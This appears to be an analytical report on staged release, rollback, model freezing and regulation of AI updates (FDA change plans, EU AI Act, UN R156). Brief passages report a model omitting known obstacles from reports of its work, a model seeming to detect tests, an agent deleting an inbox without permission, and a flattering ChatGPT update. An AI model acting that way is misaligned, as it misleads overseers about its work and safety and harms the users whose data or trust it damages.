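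OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to customers with a known regression. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI found that the model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, though it did about as well on most other tests of this kind. A release gate therefore doesn't guarantee that nothing has got worse, because the company still decides which regressions to accept.

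Cancelling a release can be expensive. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that some users responded to the cancellation by promising to switch to Anthropic's models, and argues that a private company shouldn't make such decisions alone. OpenAI's tests also found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra detected when it was being tested. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the results will make the update look safer than it is, and only monitoring real use can reveal the difference.

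Companies also stage new model releases for reasons other than finding faults. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-6 Astra to businesses so that they could fix security weaknesses before more people had access to it. Staging of this kind guards against harm from a model that works as intended, so good measurements from the first group are not enough to justify widening the release.

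### Tests for one application

A business that rents a model can't rely on the provider's tests to cover its own product. *Test Before You Deploy* proposes that each business write down what its product requires, test each kind of requirement separately, and adopt a new model only if it passes all of them. For example, a business might demand that 95% of generated database code pass its tests, that every structured answer have the right format, and that no answer contain a security violation.

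The researchers tested the idea with 25 prompts about login functions, data checks and structured output. They ran each prompt three to five times on seven Claude models and checked much of the output by hand. Login and database functions were mostly stable, but structured output varied considerably between models. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the task called for Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its answers in extra information. Either problem might break a program that expects a particular format, though a person could work around it.

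The study is useful evidence that a business can find such problems cheaply, but it is far too small to show how common they are. A prompt that fails 20% of the time has a 33% chance of passing five runs in a row. To be 95% confident that a model gets the format wrong less than 1% of the time, a business would need about 300 runs without a failure.

The small number of runs also weakens the study's suggestion that the provider made a silent change. A database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, but chance is just as plausible an explanation. If the model got that function right 80% of the time, a pass followed by a failure would happen 16% of the time without any change.

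This kind of gate also works only if the business can choose when to switch to a new version. If the provider updates without notice, the business can find problems by rerunning its tests, but its customers may find them first.

### When rollback fails

Rollback restores the old software but doesn't undo the new software's changes to stored data. Suppose a shop's AI assistant stores each customer's address as one piece of text, and an update splits it into a street and a postcode. If engineers roll back a week later, the old version can't read the addresses saved since the update. They can avoid this by first releasing a version that reads both formats but still writes the old one. Once it is running everywhere, they release a version that writes the new format. If that version fails, they can return to the previous one, which can read all the records.

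Many learned systems convert documents into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that a program can search for documents with similar meanings. Embeddings from two versions of a model usually aren't comparable, so operators who return to the old model also need its old embeddings, and must use it to create new ones for every document added since the update.

An agent's actions are harder to reverse than changes to data formats. Pearl mentions an AI agent that deleted a Meta researcher's entire inbox without permission, and rolling back an agent doesn't restore deleted emails. If a faulty agent deletes 40 inboxes an hour, a rollback after three hours prevents further deletions but leaves 120 people without their mail. Making the agent move messages to a trash folder and wait 30 days before deleting them would help more, because it reduces the harm from each mistake however long the fault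 lasts.

The old version may also be dangerous. If one release contains both a security patch and a new fault, rolling it back reopens the security hole, which attackers may have learned about from the patch. Companies can reduce this problem by releasing security patches separately, so they can undo other changes without losing the protection.

Finally, a rollback can itself break things, because people rewrite their prompts to suit a new version and other programs begin to depend on its output. This risk grows the longer the update has been live. A customer who returned from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.4 would also lose the reliable improvements that Xu and Wu found. A company that publishes its model's weights can't roll back the model for people who have downloaded them.

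### Evidence from companies that use these methods

If a staged release starts with a randomly chosen group of users and errors rise only in that group, the update is almost certainly responsible. Engineers can then estimate how many errors they prevented by multiplying the increase in errors per user by the number of users who never got the update.

Showing that staged release reduces a company's failures overall is much harder. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* reports that Netflix's method has caught bugs and performance losses before full release, but a list of successes doesn't show how many faults got through. Anthropic's trials on a small group missed all three server faults of August 2025. Microsoft's engineers ended 15.2% of severe AI incidents with a rollback, which shows that rollback is useful but not how much longer those incidents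 would have lasted without it.

Before its December outage, Cloudflare raised a memory limit gradually, which revealed a problem with a testing tool without harming customers. It then turned the tool off everywhere at once, which caused the outage. This suggests that gradual release limits damage but doesn't prove it, because the two changes were different.

There seems to be no published experiment in which a company randomly chose which releases to stage. If 2% of immediate releases caused a serious failure and staging halved that rate, the experiment would need about 2,300 releases in each group to detect the difference. At 50 releases a week, it would take nearly two years, and few companies would agree to send half of their risky changes to everyone at once.

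Comparing failures before and after a company adopts staged release is easier but can be misleading. Companies usually tighten their procedures after an unusually bad period, and the next period is likely to be better even if the new procedures do nothing. Cloudflare had two global outages in less than three weeks, so several quiet months afterwards would be weak evidence that its plan worked. It also introduced staged release of settings, safer fallbacks and stricter code reviews at around the same time, so it is difficult to tell which of them helped. In its announcement, Cloudflare predicts that the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic, but it doesn't compare outage rates before and after the changes.

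## Is it safer to freeze a system, and which changes do regulators allow?

A company can avoid bad updates by making no updates. If 2% of a team's weekly releases cause a failure, the team has a 65% chance of at least one failure from a release in a year (1 − 0.98⁵²). Freezing the system reduces that chance to zero and keeps old test results relevant. A hospital that spends six months checking version 3 of a diagnostic program can rely on the results only while its doctors use version 3.

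A frozen system keeps its known faults and security holes, and attackers can keep refining their attacks because the system doesn't change. Changes in its surroundings can also trigger a dormant fault or make a model's predictions out of date. Freezing therefore makes most sense for short periods, such as a shop's busiest week, and for systems that depend on little outside themselves.

### How frozen models decay

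The best measurements of this decay come from hospitals, which record both a model's prediction and what happened to the patient. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* examines a model that predicts which emergency patients will need a bed. The researchers trained it on data from 2016 and 2017, then simulated its use from 2018 to 2023 with and without retraining:

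| Average over six years | Never retrained | Retrained every six months | Retrained every three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.875 | 0.893 | 0.892 |
| Accuracy | 83.0% | 85.9% | 85.7% |

AUROC is the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who needs admission than to one who doesn't. By this measure, the frozen model did slightly better than it had on its training data (0.860). But its average daily error in the number of beds rose from 0.04 to 7.42, and its performance got worse mostly between 2020 and 2022.

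A model can rank patients well and still get the total wrong. If it gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of admission, the hospital will prepare 30 beds. If doctors then start admitting more patients of every kind and 37 of the 100 need beds, the hospital will be seven beds short, even though the ranking may be as good as before. However, the figure of 0.04 probably exaggerates the decay because it comes from the model's training data.

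Retraining every three months worked no better than retraining every six. Since each retraining can make some correct predictions wrong, the six-month schedule seems preferable here.

*Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* also found that a frozen model predicted admission rates less accurately than one retrained every week. The typical gap between predicted and actual rates, called the expected calibration error, was 5.2 percentage points for the frozen model and 3.1 for the retrained one.

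Updating a model doesn't always restore its performance. *Emerging algorithmic bias* follows three models that predict death, readmission and pneumonia after surgery, from 2014 to 2023. All three became less accurate and less well calibrated. Updates kept the death and pneumonia models calibrated but did not restore their accuracy. Only the readmission model, which the researchers recalibrated six times, recovered in both accuracy and calibration.

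A hospital's workflows and data can also change while its model stays frozen. *Validation is not enough* reports that worsening calibration was more closely associated with missing inputs, late data and other signs of changing workflows than with changes in the patients. A hospital that wants its test results to remain valid would therefore have to control its data pipeline as well as the model.

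These figures are for models that predict numbers from patient records, and large language models may decay differently. A frozen chatbot's information about current events will grow more outdated unless it can look them up, but its grammar won't get worse.

### Why many users can't freeze

A company that runs a model on its own machines can keep using it for as long as the machines and software last, but a company that rents one can use it only until the provider shuts it down. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before shutting down publicly released models. OpenAI promises six months' notice for most models but sometimes only two weeks for previews.

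In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched the code-sharing site GitHub for commits that moved open-source applications away from retired OpenAI, Anthropic or Google models. The search found 22,555 commits, of which 5,139 matched an official retirement notice and 3,933 concerned models that had already shut down.

Two people checked a sample of 300 matches and found that 62% were genuine migrations. Others updated a list of models or mentioned the old name for another reason. After correcting for these false matches, Kim estimated that 82% of genuine migrations came after the shutdown date (95% confidence interval 79% to 84%).

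Among the late migrations in the checked sample, 40% were repairs to a live product, 45% were planned changes with no mention of a failure, and 14% were tidying up. About a third of all genuine migrations (0.82 × 0.40) were therefore clearly emergency repairs, and the 82% figure shouldn't be read as the share of applications that broke. Kim left out developers who switched more than 30 days before the retirement announcement and couldn't see applications that their owners had abandoned, so the share of all users who were caught out could be higher or lower.

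Longer notice seems to help. Only 13% of migrations from OpenAI's Assistants API, a service for building agents, came after the shutdown, and OpenAI had given a year's notice. For Anthropic's models, with 60 to 114 days' notice, the figure was 89%. In Kim's statistical model, doubling the notice period goes with a fall of about 60% in the odds of a late migration. But individual retirements varied a lot, as these figures show (before the correction for false matches):

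| Retired model or service | Notice in days | Migrations after shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 62 | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 79% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 | 59% |
| GPT-4 Vision preview | 183 | 97% |
| Assistants API | 365 | 14% |

The strongest evidence for long notice comes from one service, and developers had to rewrite code to leave it rather than just change a name. They may have started early because they could see that the job was large.

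Most migrations were small. Applications that only sent prompts to a model typically needed six new lines of code, while those built on a fine-tuned model, which has had extra training for one purpose, needed nearly 700. Yet only 27% of the late migrations came within a month of the shutdown. Some developers may not have noticed the failure because their code hid the error message, as in one application that identified dog breeds and began to answer "Golden Retriever" every time.

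Developers who put off an update until the old model disappears also have less time to test the new one. Only 4.5% of the commit messages mentioned an evaluation or regression tests, so most of these developers would have had little chance of finding questions that the new model answered worse. Experience didn't seem to help, since in the 85 projects that faced more than one retirement, 73% of first migrations were late and so were 73% of later ones. Kim suggests an automatic check that compares the model names in a program with the providers' retirement lists and warns developers before the shutdown.

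### Approving changes in advance

Regulators can review each important change before it reaches users, but the delay leaves known faults in place for longer. Suppose a known fault makes a scan-reading program miss two tumors a week, and reviewing the repair takes 13 weeks. The program will miss 26 tumors during the review. If the review lowers the chance that the repair contains a serious new fault from 10% to 5%, it does more good than harm only if such a fault would cause more than 520 missed tumors (26 / 0.05).

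A compromise is to approve a limited set of future changes along with the original product. The FDA does this for medical devices through predetermined change control plans, which Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* traces to an FDA proposal in 2019 and a law passed in 2022. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts:

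- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, including the results it must achieve.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a program sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. Its plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as its sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, stays within a set margin of the original's. If the new version passes the planned tests, the manufacturer can release it without asking the FDA again.

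In a second version of the example, the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, and the manufacturer wants to advertise this ability. Advertising it requires a new application because the plan had no method for testing predictions. Doctors would start to use the model for a new purpose, even though it is no worse at its original task.

A change on the list can also need a new application if the manufacturer doesn't follow the protocol. In another example, a company retrains a program that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but has to judge the results against a reference standard other than the one in the protocol. The FDA would have to review that update.

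The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the version before it. This prevents a series of small permitted losses from adding up to a large one, a problem that Hamm and Zhang studied in self-edited prompts. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a lung disease. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for overall sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears). It also had to perform about as well as the previous version, or better, in each subgroup of patients.

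These targets are averages, so an update can meet them and still cause negative flips. The FDA suggests that manufacturers consider running old patient data through the new version, which could reveal such cases, and telling users about any differences that matter medically.

The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps the same three parts. Plans are voluntary. In a public briefing, *Final Guidance* (2025), FDA officials advised manufacturers to include only a few specific changes that they can test.

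Few manufacturers use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that researchers found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher figure for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 (16.7%), from a different list of devices. By either count, most manufacturers would have to submit a new application before making a significant change.

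### "Substantial modification" in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk AI systems, which include systems for hiring, education and law enforcement, as well as safety parts of products such as medical devices. A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, and must pass another after any "substantial modification".

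CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that a change is a "substantial modification" if the first assessment did not foresee or plan it, and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The Act also specifically exempts planned changes to systems that keep learning after release. A customer who makes a substantial modification takes on the legal duties of the system's provider.

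The definition covers ordinary software changes as well as retraining. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page gives a new operating system as an example of a change that may affect compliance.

CERRE, a think tank, illustrates the difficulties with the example of a retailer that buys a program to rank job applicants. If the retailer also starts using it to choose employees for promotion and adds a feature that analyzes videos of candidates, the change is probably substantial. It is less clear whether the change is substantial if the retailer retrains the program on the past year's applications, or only lowers the score needed for the shortlist. Lowering the score changes no code or training data, but it could alter who gets an interview.

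The FDA gives manufacturers much more detail than the EU AI Act does about what to put in a plan. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how precisely a company must describe its planned changes. A company could therefore describe them broadly and leave itself a lot of freedom, or describe them narrowly and need frequent reassessments.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to the regulation, a system on the market before the relevant date can stay exempt as long as its design doesn't change significantly.

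This exemption gives companies a reason to freeze their systems. Suppose a company sells an old hiring program that treats older applicants unfairly, and fixing it would require a new design. The redesign would bring the whole program under the Act, which the company could avoid by leaving the fault in place. Other laws, such as those against discrimination, might still force the company to fix it.

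### Software updates in vehicles

Many countries require type approval, in which an authority approves a vehicle's design before the manufacturer can sell it. A later software update could change an approved car's brakes or steering. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), in force since January 2021, aims to ensure that a vehicle's software continues to comply with the type approval, according to Zastrow (2021) of the carmaker Stellantis.

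The regulation mainly controls how a manufacturer manages updates. According to itemis' *UNECE R156*, the manufacturer needs an audited management system and must be able to prove which software version runs on each vehicle type and whether an update affects the approval. UL, a testing and certification company, adds that a vehicle must be able to return to its previous state if an update fails or stops partway.

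That protects a driver whose car loses its connection during an installation. It wouldn't necessarily help if the update installed correctly but made the car brake for no reason, as a Tesla update did in 2021. The version records would then help the manufacturer quickly identify the affected cars.

| Rules | What they cover | Changes that need no new approval | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plan | AI medical devices | Changes made according to the plan, and minor changes | Voluntary, in use |
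| EU AI Act | High-risk AI systems | Changes planned in the first assessment, or that affect neither compliance nor purpose | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| UN Regulation 156 | Road vehicles | Updates that don't affect the type approval | In force since 2021 |

### Do the rules reduce failures?

There is no good evidence yet that any of these rules reduces failures. The EU's rules on high-risk systems don't apply yet, so they can't have had a measurable effect. The Fibresolve update shows that a company can improve a device under an FDA plan, but it doesn't show that the plan prevented a fault.

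Comparing recalls of devices with and without plans would tell us little at present, because so few devices have plans. Manufacturers recalled about 4.8% of the AI devices that Ren and colleagues followed. If the 43 devices with plans had the same risk, the chance that none would be recalled is 12% (0.952⁴³). Companies that write plans may also be more careful in other ways, and a plan may lead them to release more updates. A fair test would count failures per update and compare similar devices over the same period.

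UN Regulation 156 has been in force longer, but carmakers have also been adding more software and updating it more often. A simple count of failures before and after 2021 would mix the effect of the regulation with the effects of these changes. The regulation's version records could help researchers separate them, if manufacturers shared the records.

### Too slow or too loose

Critics who think such rules are too slow worry that companies will leave faults in place to avoid another assessment. CERRE warns that a broad reading of "substantial modification" could discourage improvements, and recommends that routine updates generally not count as one. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the members that supported CERRE's series of papers, and they would benefit from lighter rules. The concern is still reasonable, because delays hurt users as well as companies.

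Strict rules could also hinder staged release. The AI Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market, but not "testing in real-world conditions". High-risk systems have a separate legal route for such tests, while CERRE finds no equivalent for general-purpose models. If regulators treated every small trial as a full release, companies might run fewer trials and find fewer faults before an update reached everyone.

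Others may find the rules too loose, because an update can meet all its own targets and still cause a failure elsewhere. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital where one program estimates each patient's risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to set how sensitive its alarms are afterwards. The first program's maker recalibrates it under an approved plan, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. But the alarm program has not changed and was designed for the old risk scores, so a patient whose score falls from high to medium may now get a less sensitive alarm.

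The rules also don't cover many of the products that change most often. A general-purpose chatbot usually has no initial conformity assessment to compare a new version with, so the EU's test for substantial modification doesn't fit it well. The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users would probably not have needed a new assessment under this test, even if the rules had applied at the time.

Small losses can also add up over a series of updates when none of them is reassessed. CERRE suggests that regulators could periodically check whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification. This would add work for companies, but they could keep releasing routine updates between checks.
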